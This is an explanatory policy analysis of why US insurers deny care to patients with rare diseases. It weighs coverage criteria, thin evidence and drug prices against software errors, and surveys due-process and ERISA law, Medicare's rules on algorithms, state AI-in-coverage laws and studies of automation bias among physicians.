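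Many such rules come from the trials that led to a drug's approval. Jenkins, Rucker and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial health plans use of patient subgroup restrictions*, found that 20 percent of orphan drug policies limited coverage to certain groups of patients. They compared 936 of these limits with the trials' entry requirements. About 60 percent matched, 12 percent were looser and 7 percent were stricter. The remaining 20 percent or so relied on criteria the trials had not used to select patients.

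A coverage limit that matches the trial population is easier to defend, but it can still exclude atypical patients. Researchers leave them out of the trial to keep the results clear, and the insurer then denies them coverage because nobody has tested the drug on people like them.

Insurers' coverage policies can also lag behind changes to a drug's FDA label. *The timeliness of health plan drug coverage policy changes* (Enright, Beinfeld and colleagues, 2026) examined policies that needed updating after the FDA changed who could take a drug. When the FDA widened the group, insurers took a median of 32 weeks to update their policies. If the change let patients skip an earlier treatment, insurers updated fewer than half of the policies within two years. They were no slower for orphan drugs than for other drugs. Some insurers may have approved individual patients before updating the policy.

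### When no drug is approved for the disease

Most rare diseases have no approved treatment, so the Tufts comparisons don't apply to them. Doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug off-label, but insurers don't always have to pay for it.

Medicare's outpatient drug benefit, Part D, is especially strict. Except for cancer drugs, which have somewhat looser rules, a plan may cover a drug only for a use that the FDA has approved or that one of two drug reference works supports. It can't pay for any other use, however strong the doctor's argument. Federal law also lets state Medicaid programs refuse to cover such uses. Private coverage depends on the plan's contract and on state law, and many states protect off-label cancer treatment more than other off-label treatment.

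These reference works rely on published evidence. A drug that helps people with a very rare disease may be described only in a few case reports and never be listed in either work. Software that checks the references and denies the drug would then be applying the law correctly.

Christopher Phillips, a Kentucky rheumatologist, says in AJMC's *How Prior Authorization Can Impact Patients With Rare Disease* that some private insurers cover off-label uses if the doctor sends suitable documents. But policies change every year and patients switch plans, so they may have to start again.

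AJMC also describes Brooklyn Johnson, a student with lupus and juvenile dermatomyositis, a rare disease that inflames the skin and muscles. Her insurer refused an antibody treatment because the request wrongly listed lupus as her main diagnosis. After she resolved that, insurers refused to pay for infusions in a hospital rather than at home or in an infusion center. Later, an insurer approved surgery on her knees and then denied it because there was more evidence for the operation on hips. Nothing in her account suggests that software caused these denials.

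### Deborah Sobel's denial

Deborah Sobel blames an algorithm for her insurance denial. She tells her story in *Perils of AI in Healthcare*, an article by Cryer and Sobel for the Global Liver Institute, a patient advocacy group.

Sobel has autoimmune myelofibrosis, an extremely rare disease in which the immune system attacks the bone marrow. She used to need a blood transfusion every two weeks. About ten years before the dispute, her doctor found that she could avoid transfusions by taking cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system. Her disease has no diagnosis code, so the doctor used the code for a different autoimmune disease and added a note. Her insurer paid for the drug.

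Then she switched to Medicare Advantage. The new insurer repeatedly rejected the prescription, telling her pharmacist the drug was not indicated for the disease in the code. Sobel says neither she nor her doctor could reach anyone at the insurer who would discuss it, and that a customer service representative called only after her senator intervened. After more than three months, as her medicine was running out, she and her doctor argued the case before an administrative law judge and won.

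At the hearing, the insurer would not accept that the bone marrow disease justified cyclosporine. It wanted to cover the drug for primary biliary cholangitis, a liver disease she also has. Sobel thought the company was looking for an excuse. It may instead have been looking for a use that Medicare's rules allowed it to cover, though her account doesn't say whether either reference work supported cyclosporine for either disease.

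Her story shows how a substitute code can work for years at one insurer and fail at the next. It doesn't show that software made the decision, although repeated rejections at a pharmacy suggest an automatic check, since pharmacies normally submit claims electronically and get an answer within seconds. A Medicare appeal normally reaches a judge only after the insurer and an outside reviewer have each considered it, so if hers followed that route, people probably upheld the denial as well.

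Even if software issued the first rejection, a person who saw only the substitute code might have done the same. Cyclosporine is an old drug with generic versions, so its price is unlikely to explain the rejection.

### Why insurers are cautious

Price matters a great deal for newer drugs. Some cost millions of dollars for a single treatment, and others cost hundreds of thousands every year for life. A single $2 million treatment costs a plan with 50,000 members $40 per member.

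The evidence for drugs for rare diseases can be very limited. Some trials had fewer than 20 patients, according to pharmacist Wescott (2026) in *Rare Disease Coverage Decisions Require Ongoing Evidence Review*. She says insurers often have to consult the few doctors who treat a disease, and should revisit their decisions every 6 or 12 months as evidence accumulates. She also warns against needless requirements, such as asking again for proof of a genetic marker when a patient renews a prescription.

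Eteplirsen shows why insurers and families can both have a reasonable case. The FDA approved it because it raised levels of a muscle protein in some patients, but according to its label, no clinical benefit had yet been established. The five insurers that refused to cover it called it experimental. But a boy who was losing the ability to walk could lose his chance to benefit while his family waited for better evidence.

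Insurers do restrict coverage more often when costs are higher. Chambers and colleagues found that the most expensive orphan drugs were about twice as likely to have restrictions as the cheapest, as were drugs for the most common of the rare diseases, which more patients would use. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that in later Tufts research, insurers were also more likely to restrict drugs that gave poor value for money.

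An older analysis, *Are payers treating orphan drugs differently?*, found that insurers restricted orphan drugs more than other drugs, and argued that the restrictions made little economic sense because so few people took orphan drugs. That argument has weakened as orphan drugs' share of US prescription drug spending has grown, from 4 percent in 1997 to 10 percent by 2017.

### How to tell the causes apart

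Suppose a man has had ALS for three years and his insurer covers edaravone only during the first two years of the disease. A careful nurse and a flawless program would both deny his request. If he had been ill for only 18 months and a program denied him because it misread the date, the software would have caused the denial. Specialists would have to compare a sample of denials with the insurer's criteria to tell these cases apart.

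| Main cause of the denial | What specialists would find | If a careful person applied the same criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria that exclude a justified use | The patient needs the treatment but fails a written rule | Same denial |
| Thin evidence or high price | The benefit is uncertain, or small for the cost | Usually the same denial |
| Software error | The patient meets the rules | Approval |

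The first two causes overlap, because insurers often write narrow criteria when a drug is expensive or poorly tested. Software can also increase denials without making any errors. Cigna's PxDx, for instance, let the company cheaply enforce rules on claims it had previously paid without checking.

The evidence for the first two causes is stronger. The restrictions in the Tufts studies appear in the insurers' own documents, and most were written before insurers had today's language models. Wescott says a pharmacist spends up to an hour on each rare-disease claim instead of relying on automation. If this practice is common, software can't explain many denials of the most expensive drugs, but she doesn't say how many insurers work this way.

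In the Texas study, no diagnosis code made insurers more likely to approve exome sequencing, a genetic test. This is weak evidence that insurers weren't mainly matching codes to a list, because then they should have approved requests with some codes more often than others. However, the study may have had too few requests to detect such a difference.

Denial rates from before and after an insurer adopted a tool would help show whether the tool affected denials, but only with the right comparisons. In this invented example, one insurer starts using new software and another does not.

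| | Denied before | Denied after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Insurer with new software** | | | |
| Rare conditions | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| Common conditions | 10% | 12% | +2 points |
| **Insurer without it** | | | |
| Rare conditions | 20% | 26% | +6 points |
| Common conditions | 10% | 11% | +1 point |

At the first insurer, the denial rate rose 8 percentage points more for rare conditions than for common ones. At the second, it rose 5 points more, perhaps because expensive new drugs came onto the market. If the two insurers were otherwise alike, the software accounts for the 3-point difference between them. But with 1,000 rare-disease requests at each insurer in each period, the margin of error would be about 5 points, too wide to detect a 3-point effect. With 10,000 requests, it would be less than 2 points.

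Comparing denial rates before and after an insurer adopts software could mislead. Kang, Odouard and Gresenz (2025), in *Claim Denials for Cancer-Related Next-Generation Sequencing in Medicare*, found that Medicare denied 23 percent of claims for advanced genetic tests in cancer patients from 2016 to 2021. The rate rose over that period even though Medicare had introduced a national policy to clarify what it covered. If an insurer had installed an AI tool in those years, critics might have blamed the tool for the whole increase.

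Medicare's WISeR pilot has the same weakness. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients complain of errors and delays. But the pilot introduced AI and prior authorization together, for services that mostly needed no approval before, so comparing the pilot states with others would measure the combined effect of both changes.

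*Variation in medical claim denials* uses a large commercial claims dataset to compare insurers. For doctors' services, Medicaid initially denied 15.1 percent of claims, Medicare Advantage 10.5 percent and commercial plans 7.8 percent. Researchers could break such figures down by diagnosis code, but to tell whether software is the cause, they would also need insurers to disclose when each tool was adopted and which claims it handled.

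An insurer could get a clearer answer by randomly sending half of its rare-disease requests through the software and half straight to human reviewers, with the same criteria for both. Specialists who didn't know which route a request had taken could then judge which denials were wrong. Any difference in wrongful denials too large to be due to chance would come from the software and how reviewers used it, because price, evidence and criteria would be the same for both groups.

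## What kind of review does the law promise a patient?

The kind of review the law promises depends on who pays for the care. The Constitution requires Medicaid and original Medicare to use fair procedures when they take benefits away. It generally does not bind private insurers, which must follow statutes, regulations and their own contracts. The Supreme Court has never settled whether it binds Medicare Advantage plans. For a patient with a rare disease, external review comes closest to guaranteeing a reviewer who knows the condition, but few patients request it.

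### Due process in public programs

The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments bar the federal and state governments from taking a person's property without due process of law, which roughly means a fair procedure. Benefits count as property if a statute entitles people to them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials could not stop welfare payments without first holding a hearing where the recipient could present evidence and question witnesses. Otherwise, a family wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while it appealed.

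Six years later, the Court asked for less in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. George Eldridge had lost his Social Security disability benefits after officials decided from his file that he could work. The Court held that a hearing after the payments stopped was enough, since he would get back pay if he won. It told courts to weigh three factors:

1. What the person stands to lose.
2. How likely the current procedure is to produce a wrong decision, and how much an extra safeguard would help.
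3. What the safeguard would cost the government in money and administrative work.

Suppose a state Medicaid program's software ends a woman's infusions for a rare nerve disease because her diagnosis code is not on its list. The first factor in Mathews v. Eldridge, the private interest at stake, favors her more than it favored Eldridge, because back payments won't restore nerves that die while she waits.

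The other two factors depend on how often the software is wrong. Suppose 30 percent of denials for rare conditions are wrong, compared with 2 percent for common conditions, and that a specialist's review costs $300 and catches half of the errors. Reviewing 1,000 denials costs $300,000. For rare conditions, this corrects 150 errors at $2,000 each. For common conditions, it corrects 10 errors at $30,000 each. A court might find that the state owes a specialist's review to patients with rare conditions but not to patients with common ones.

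This argument is harder to make because the Court wrote in *Mathews* that procedures should reflect the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions." The state could reply that its software is nearly always right. The woman's lawyers would have to persuade the court to consider patients with rare conditions as a group, and would need error rates for that group, which hardly anyone collects. The judge who struck down Idaho's budget formula was willing to consider more than its average results, but Idaho's own staff had estimated how many people the formula failed.

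Due process allows fixed rules. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court let the government decide disability claims using a grid of age, education, work experience and physical ability, partly because claimants could offer evidence that the grid did not fit them. An atypical patient needs the same opportunity when software applies a coverage rule.

In a less well-known case, *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a federal court in Connecticut reached the opposite result. It held that Medicare's contractors had violated due process by routinely denying certain kinds of physical therapy based on improper presumptions, according to a summary in the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's *Grijalva v. Shalala* (1996). An estimate of the average patient's recovery time could become such a presumption if a public program treated it as a limit.

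### Why private insurers are different

The leading case on private insurers is the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance Co. et al. v. Sullivan et al* (1999). Pennsylvania let workers' compensation insurers withhold payment for a disputed treatment while independent reviewers decided whether it was reasonable and necessary. Injured workers argued they should have had a chance to respond before payments stopped.

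The Court ruled against the workers because due process restrains governments, and the insurers made the decision to withhold payment. Extensive state regulation did not change this, nor did the requirement that insurers file a form with a state agency before withholding payment. The workers would have needed to show a much closer connection between the state and that decision, such as strong state encouragement to withhold the money. By the same reasoning, someone with an employer or Marketplace plan can't normally make a due process claim about an insurer's algorithm.

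The Court also held that the workers had no property right to payment until they had shown that the treatment was reasonable and necessary (Nuzzo, 2000, *Private Insurers Suspending Workers' Compensation Benefits Are Not State Actors*). In public programs too, a patient who asks for a new drug for a rare disease may have a weaker constitutional claim than someone whose treatment the state has already approved, because she is usually still trying to show that the drug is reasonable and necessary. But the Court left open whether a pending claim is a form of property, and federal Medicaid law gives people a hearing after a denial in any case.

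### The unsettled position of Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage insurers are private companies that deliver a government benefit. In 1993, five Arizona patients in an earlier version of the program sued the government over denials by their health maintenance organization (HMO). The trial judge found that HMOs' denial notices were often illegible, gave no specific reason and did not tell patients they could send more evidence.

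The trial judge had ordered clear notices in 12-point type, informal in-person hearings and faster decisions in urgent cases. The Ninth Circuit upheld his ruling in *Grijalva v. Shalala* (1998). It held that HMOs act for the federal government when they deny Medicare services, so due process applies. Weighing the *Mathews* factors, it found that patients might never get care their HMO refused, that an appeal was useless to someone who didn't know the reason for the denial, and that better notices would cost little.

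The government's best precedent was a 1982 case in which the Supreme Court treated nursing homes' decisions to move Medicaid patients elsewhere as private medical judgments. The Ninth Circuit answered that HMOs, by contrast, were mainly interpreting Medicare's coverage rules. That distinction is hard to apply to a patient who recovers slowly, because the insurer has to judge both what Medicare covers and whether the patient still needs skilled care.

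The government appealed, arguing in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Shalala v. Grijalva* petition that Congress had since created a new program with much stronger protections. According to the Center for Medicare Advocacy, which represented the patients, the Supreme Court vacated the ruling and told the lower courts to reconsider the case in light of *Sullivan* and the new law. The Ninth Circuit's decision is therefore no longer binding, although the Supreme Court never said it was wrong.

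The two sides then settled. According to California Healthline's *HCFA Proposes New Rules for Medicare+Choice Enrollees*, the settlement led to proposed rules on advance notice and fast-track appeals for patients whose care an insurer is about to end. Patients in nursing facilities still have these rights. They get at least two days' notice and can ask an independent reviewer for a quick decision. Two days is little time to find a specialist in a rare disease, but at this stage the insurer has to prove that ending coverage is correct.

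### What employer and Marketplace plans owe

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) requires employer plans to give members a "full and fair" review of denied claims. Under the Labor Department's regulations, members have 180 days to appeal. The person who decides the appeal can't be the one who issued the denial or that person's subordinate, and can't defer to the first decision. If the denial rested on a medical judgment, the plan must consult a health professional trained in the relevant field.

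That duty to consult an expert begins only at the appeal. ERISA's regulations don't require a clinician to see the request before the first denial, although the plan's own terms or state law may. KFF notes that the Labor Department has not explained what "full and fair" means when a plan uses AI. The department has sued a large claims administrator for allegedly denying claims in bulk without judging each patient's medical need. The case set no precedent because it ended in a settlement, which included a fund for members.

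External review began as a state protection, and the case that secured it involved an unusual patient. Debra Moran had pain and numbness in her shoulder and wanted a complex operation by a surgeon outside her HMO's network, but the HMO would pay only for a standard operation. She paid about $95,000 for the complex one herself, and an independent surgeon appointed under Illinois law later judged it medically necessary.

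The HMO argued that ERISA overrode the Illinois law. In 2002, the Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. The majority compared the review to a second opinion, according to ThinkAdvisor's *High Court Upholds Illinois External Review Law* (2002). The dissenters objected to letting different state rules govern the same kind of claim.

That decision did not help people in self-funded plans, which state insurance laws generally can't regulate. The Affordable Care Act later extended external review to private coverage generally, including self-funded plans, and the reviewer's decision binds the insurer. The federal version covers denials that involve medical judgment, so a patient may have no right to it if the insurer's only stated reason is that the plan excludes the service.

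### Medicare's rules on algorithms

Medicare Advantage insurers have more detailed duties. Under the text in force in July 2026, published in eCFR's *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections*, they must base each medical necessity decision on Medicare's coverage criteria and on the patient's medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. Those provisions don't mention algorithms. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024) explains how they apply to software:

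- An insurer breaks the rule if its algorithm decides coverage from a larger data set instead of the patient's own records.
- An insurer can use software to predict how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility, but can't end coverage on the prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient and find that she no longer qualifies.
- Software can't apply criteria that the insurer has not published, or change the criteria over time.

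The second point directly addresses the harm that the nH Predict plaintiffs allege, but an insurer can still use a prediction to decide when to reassess someone. The point appears in a memo, which CMS could withdraw more easily than a regulation, although the duty to consider each patient's circumstances would remain.

CMS tells insurers to check a tool for bias before using it, but lists only traits such as race, sex, age and disability, so an insurer could follow this advice without testing the tool on rare diseases. According to KFF, the Trump administration did not finalize a proposed regulation on bias in Medicare Advantage insurers' AI. CMS's *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026) also dropped a requirement for insurers to publish yearly equity analyses, which would have shown how prior authorization affected disabled members and other groups.

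Another Medicare rule protects people who switch plans. For at least 90 days, most Medicare Advantage plans can't require prior authorization for a treatment that a new member is already receiving. This would help someone who depends on regular infusions at a clinic. Drugs from a pharmacy usually fall under Part D, which has separate rules, so the protection would not have applied to Deborah Sobel, whose new insurer rejected her cyclosporine.

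CMS said that in 2024 it would audit insurers covering about 88 percent of Medicare Advantage members to check compliance, and that physicians would recheck some denials. The rules also change often. CMS proposed another large package of them in November 2026, according to *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026).

### Who counts as an expert?

The required expertise differs between programs.

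| Decision | Who must make it or advise on it |
|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage denial | A clinician with expertise appropriate for the service |
| Medicaid managed care denial | A person with expertise in the patient's medical needs |
| Appeal in an employer plan | A clinician with training and experience in the relevant field of medicine |
| External review, under a model law that many states follow | A clinician with recent experience of treating the same or a similar condition |

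The Medicare Advantage wording ties the reviewer's expertise to the service requested, not to the patient's disease. If a patient with a rare muscle disease requests a powered wheelchair, a rehabilitation doctor who has never seen that disease could probably decide the request. On appeal, the insurer's physician does not always need to share the treating doctor's specialty. The Medicaid wording is better for this patient because it refers to her needs, but the plan still has a lot of discretion over what counts as "appropriate expertise."

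Even the external review standard can be hard to meet. If only five doctors in the country regularly treat a disease, one may be the patient's own doctor and the others may have worked with that doctor, which could disqualify them as independent reviewers. The review then goes to a doctor who treats a similar condition. That may be good enough if the reviewer recognizes the differences and consults a doctor who knows the disease.

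### What reasons must the insurer give?

Under ERISA's regulations, a denial notice must give the specific reason and identify the plan terms behind it. If the plan relied on an internal guideline, the notice must include the guideline or offer a free copy. It must also explain any clinical judgment or offer to do so. Members can ask for every document the plan considered or generated while deciding the claim, even those it did not rely on. These documents probably include a score that software produced for that patient, but not the software's code or training data.

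Medicare Advantage insurers must publish their internal coverage criteria, along with the evidence and reasoning behind them, on a free public website. This lets a specialist check whether the criteria address a rare disease. According to CMS's *Response to comments (60-day)*, some commenters complained that insurers still make the criteria hard to find.

None of these federal rules clearly requires an insurer to tell a patient that software helped decide her case. In July 2026, two House committees unanimously approved the Medicare Advantage bill on reporting AI use. But insurers would report to the government rather than to each patient, according to LeadingAge (2026), an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people.

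### What evidence is enough?

Medicare Advantage insurers may write their own coverage criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete. They have to support those criteria with guidelines from medical specialty organizations or with strong research, such as large randomized trials. CMS says an insurer should not write criteria if no such evidence exists.

This partly helps patients with rare diseases, because an insurer needs strong evidence for any restrictive rule of its own and can't justify one by citing the lack of a large trial. But without specific criteria, the reviewer has to decide whether a treatment is "reasonable and necessary," and the regulation does not specify whether a report on a handful of patients is enough evidence. The American Hospital Association reported that CMS had put off further changes to the rules on internal criteria (AHA, 2025).

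In employer plans, the contract largely determines what counts as sufficient evidence, and many contracts exclude experimental treatment. In a 2003 case about disability benefits, the Supreme Court ruled that ERISA plans need not give special weight to the treating doctor's opinion, though they can't arbitrarily ignore it. This rule is reasonable when any specialist could judge the case, but it is harder on a patient whose own doctor is one of the few people who know the disease.

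If the dispute reaches court, judges usually look only at the evidence the plan had. They also defer to the plan's decision if the contract gives the plan discretion, as many contracts do. A patient with a rare disease should therefore submit case reports and specialists' letters during the internal appeal, because a judge may refuse to consider them later.

External reviewers under the federal process have more freedom. They decide the case from scratch, consider the treating doctor's recommendation, and can disregard the insurer's clinical criteria if these conflict with the plan's terms or the law. External review is probably the best chance for a patient who has a persuasive specialist but weak published evidence for her treatment.

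### What can a patient win?

Patients who prove that a denial was wrong often can't get compensation for the harm it caused. Ruby Calad's surgeon wanted her to stay in the hospital longer after an operation. A Cigna nurse decided that Calad did not meet the plan's criteria, and Calad went home, then returned to the hospital with complications. She sued under a Texas law that made insurers liable for careless coverage decisions. In 2004, the Supreme Court ruled that ERISA preempts such suits. According to California Healthline's *Supreme Court Decision Limits Lawsuits Against HMOs in State Courts*, the Court distinguished these coverage decisions from the medical decisions for which patients can sue for malpractice.

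Under ERISA, Calad could have sued for the benefit itself, meaning the cost of the extra days, and perhaps for legal fees. In Moran's case, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the independent external reviewer could change the decision about medical necessity, but the patient could still recover only what ERISA allows in a suit for benefits. ERISA does not cover people who buy their own insurance, and many of them can seek damages under state law.

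These limits weaken insurers' incentive to avoid mistakes. Suppose an employer plan wrongly denies a $60,000 drug to 100 patients, and five of them sue and win. The plan pays $300,000 plus any legal fees, instead of the $6 million that covering all 100 would have cost. It owes nothing extra if one of the five lost the ability to walk while going without the drug. Members can also sue over breaches of fiduciary duty, as in the Cigna case, but KFF reports that they have not yet won such a suit against an employer over a health plan.

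Public programs have limits too. In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), people who had wrongly lost Social Security disability benefits sued the responsible officials for the harm they suffered before their benefits were restored. The Supreme Court rejected the suit because Congress had already created a way to restore benefits. Medicaid patients may have more options because they can sometimes sue state officials, as in Arkansas. In Medicare Advantage, federal law preempts many state-law claims, including most of those against UnitedHealth.

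### The European Union's rules

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. It applies to both public and private payers. European data protection regulators give decisions about access to health services as an example, so the article should cover coverage denials. Software may still decide alone in some cases, such as with the person's explicit consent, but that person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. Decisions based on health data face tighter limits. Article 22 may not apply if a person makes the final decision, although the EU's top court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision when a lender relies on it heavily. An estimate of a patient's recovery time might count too, if the insurer's staff almost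 always followed it. The EU's AI Act also classes software as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for public health care. For private health insurers, its high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing but doesn't mention claims decisions.

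## Does requiring a human reviewer protect unusual patients?

As a safeguard, most state laws on AI in health insurance require a person to make the decision to deny care. But experiments show that doctors often accept wrong suggestions from software, and a reviewer who has never seen a disease is poorly placed to notice a mistake about it. Researchers don't appear to have tested how often insurers' reviewers catch errors in rare cases.

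### What California requires

The best-known of these laws is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), which took effect in January 2025. Its main rules are:

- Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other health professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" may do so.
- That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the patient's individual circumstances.
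- Software may not base its output "solely on a group dataset."
- Insurers must periodically review how well their software performs and revise it to make it more accurate.
- When an insurer writes to a doctor about a denial, it must give the name and direct phone number of the person responsible.

The law covers any "algorithm, or other software tool," so it applies to fixed rules as well as AI. It also covers reviews before, during and after treatment. It requires the doctor to consider each patient's history, so a doctor who signs a batch of denials without opening the files would seem to break it.

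Insurers normally have five business days to decide, or 72 hours in urgent cases. They can take longer if they need to consult an expert, which could be especially useful for rare conditions, but they must tell the patient which expert they will consult and when they expect to decide.

Other parts of the law are weaker than they look. The reviewer has to understand the issues raised by the requested service, but not necessarily the patient's disease. The ban on relying "solely" on group data arguably doesn't cover a tool like nH Predict, which also uses the patient's own age, diagnoses and physical function. An insurer could meet its duty to review its software by checking only the software's average accuracy.

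Two agencies enforce the law. The Department of Managed Health Care oversees health maintenance organizations and many other plans. It checks compliance during its regular on-site surveys, and it can inspect the software and fine a plan for each failure. The Department of Insurance oversees the other state-regulated health insurers.

### How other states' laws differ

More than a dozen states have passed laws on AI in coverage decisions, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), though some have not taken effect yet. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026) summarizes several of the earlier laws, and Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) covers most of the newer ones. The table compares eight laws already in force.

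| State | Passed | Limit on software | Disclosure and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2024 | May not deny, delay or modify care | Regulators can inspect the software |
| Maryland | 2025 | Must consider the patient's own history and circumstances | The state can audit the software |
| Nebraska | 2025 | May not be the sole basis for a denial | Insurers must tell patients and doctors that they use AI |
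| Texas | 2025 | May not make any part of a denial | The insurance commissioner can inspect the software at any time |
| Alabama | 2026 | May not decide alone | Insurers must disclose AI use and certify each year that they monitor accuracy |
| Iowa | 2026 | May not be the sole basis for a denial | No reporting specific to AI |
| Minnesota | 2026 | May not deny without human review | Insurers must tell patients and the state that they use AI |
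| Washington | 2026 | May approve, but may not deny without human review | The insurance commissioner can audit insurers' AI policies |

A law that only forbids software from being the "sole" basis for a denial leaves open how much the human reviewer has to contribute, so an insurer might argue that a quick signature is enough. Texas law goes much further and bars automated systems from making a denial "wholly or partly," according to the American Medical Association's *Issue brief state legislative update AI health care*. But Texas still allows software for administrative support, and it isn't obvious whether a list of the criteria a patient fails to meet counts as support or as part of the denial.

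Utah has tried to stop reviewers from signing off on denials too quickly. From January 2027, anyone there who denies a request on medical grounds must use independent medical judgment and can't rely solely on a recommendation from another source, according to National Law Review. Laws in Colorado and Georgia also take effect that month.

Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) requires denial notices to state the credentials, board certifications and specialty of the clinician who oversaw the decision. The law doesn't require that clinician to specialize in the patient's disease. But if an orthopedic surgeon has refused a drug for a rare immune disease, the patient can see this and raise it on appeal.

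Washington's deadlines are also much shorter than California's. Once an insurer has the necessary information, it has three calendar days to decide a standard electronic request and one day to decide an urgent one. Quick decisions help most patients, but three days may not be long enough to find one of the few doctors who know a very rare disease.

In 2026, Maryland also began requiring insurers to report their denials to the state every quarter. The insurance commissioner can investigate a significant increase, but an increase limited to one rare disease would probably be too small to show up in the totals.

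### Which patients the laws don't reach

State insurance law generally doesn't apply to employers' self-funded plans, which cover roughly two-thirds of workers with job-based insurance, according to Roosevelt Forward's *How a 1974 Law Made AI-Powered Insurance Denials All But Impossible* (2025). Medicare Advantage and original Medicare follow federal rules instead. California's law applies to Medicaid managed care plans only if the state gets any federal approval it needs, and Washington's legislature has said it wants to extend its protections to such plans "as soon as feasible."

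The laws also leave out some decisions in the plans they do cover. Most apply to judgments about medical necessity, and KFF notes that they don't necessarily cover administrative decisions, such as a finding that the plan excludes a service. An insurer could therefore automatically deny a patient's request because of a missing or invalid code, even in a state with a strict law.

In June 2025, dozens of insurers voluntarily pledged that medical professionals would review every decision to withhold approval on clinical grounds. They also promised to require prior authorization for fewer services, explain denials more clearly, and honor another insurer's approval for 90 days when a patient switches plans mid-treatment. The 90-day promise could help people with chronic rare diseases, who may otherwise have to justify their treatment again to each new insurer.

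The insurers' pledge of medical review changed little, because they said they were already doing it. The pledge is also voluntary, so patients can't enforce it in court, and it sets no standard for how long a review should take or what the reviewer should know about the disease.

### Could the federal government override these laws?

President Trump has tried to limit state regulation of AI, including laws that protect patients. In 2025, Republicans in Congress failed to pass a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That December, Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge those that conflict with federal policy. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court or Congress to act.

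Neither had overturned a state law on AI in coverage review by July 2026, when Manatt Health published its survey. The order had also required the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws by March 11, but the department had not yet published its list. The Justice Department had joined one lawsuit, in which the AI company xAI challenged Colorado's broad law on algorithmic discrimination, not its separate law on health insurers. A court paused enforcement of the discrimination law in April, and Colorado replaced it with a much narrower one in May.

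Congress could still override the state laws. In its proposed framework, the administration asks Congress to preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws but keep general consumer protection laws. KFF says it is an open question whether rules for insurers would be preempted. Two House members released a draft bill in June 2026 that would preempt state laws on how companies develop AI models, which might leave states free to regulate how insurers use them.

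The dispute crosses party lines. KFF Health News places Florida's Republican governor and Maryland's Democratic leaders on one side, and Trump and California's Democratic governor on the other. Alabama and Washington, which rarely agree on health policy, both passed laws in 2026.

### Do people correct the software's mistakes?

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when they have the information to see that it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan for this bias. Each doctor diagnosed six invented patients, with advice from ChatGPT. Half saw the model's real advice, while the others saw advice with deliberate errors for three of the patients.

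The doctors who saw only the real advice scored 85 percent on average, and those who saw the errors scored 73 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The second group saw bad advice for only half of the patients, so the effect on those patients was probably about twice as large. All the doctors had already completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically.

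An earlier experiment shows how much expertise matters. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 breast X-rays into standard categories of suspicion. The radiologists believed that AI had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
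|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were good. When they were bad, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to get the right answer, but were still wrong more than half the time.

Suppose software wrongly recommends denying care to 100 patients. Reviewers would correct 46 of those recommendations if they resisted them as well as the very experienced radiologists did, but only 20 if they did as well as the inexperienced ones. The lower figure is more relevant to rare diseases, because nearly every reviewer is inexperienced with them.

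Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) studied models that were wrong about a particular kind of patient, which is closer to the problem of rare conditions. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 457 clinicians judged the causes of breathing failure in case descriptions based on real hospital patients. The clinicians were 73 percent accurate on their own. A well-functioning model that explained its predictions raised their accuracy by 4 percentage points. Models with a built-in bias, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in everyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11 points. Explaining the biased predictions by highlighting the parts of the X-ray behind them did not significantly reduce the harm.

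People can make better decisions with software than alone, as long as the software is usually right about that kind of patient. Its advice may make the reviewer less accurate when the patient is unlike those in its training data.

All three experiments were about diagnosis, and insurers' reviewers work differently. Many insurers say their software is approve-only, so it may never recommend a denial, but a referral could still influence the reviewer. Suppose software approves the easy cases, and 80 percent of the requests it refers do not meet the criteria. A reviewer will soon expect problems in every referred file, including the file of a patient referred only because the software had processed no cases like hers.

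The way software presents a case can also influence a reviewer. If a language model summarizes a 300-page record and omits the eye doctor's note that points to a rare disease, a reviewer who reads only the summary can't correct the mistake. Most of the state laws would count reading the summary as human review.

### Why rare cases get too little time

Disagreeing with the software usually takes a reviewer more work than agreeing with it. If an insurer expects a doctor to finish 40 cases in an eight-hour day, the doctor has 12 minutes for each, enough to read 24 pages of a 300-page record at two pages a minute. If five patients with rare diseases each need an hour, the doctor has three hours left for the other 35 cases, or about five minutes each.

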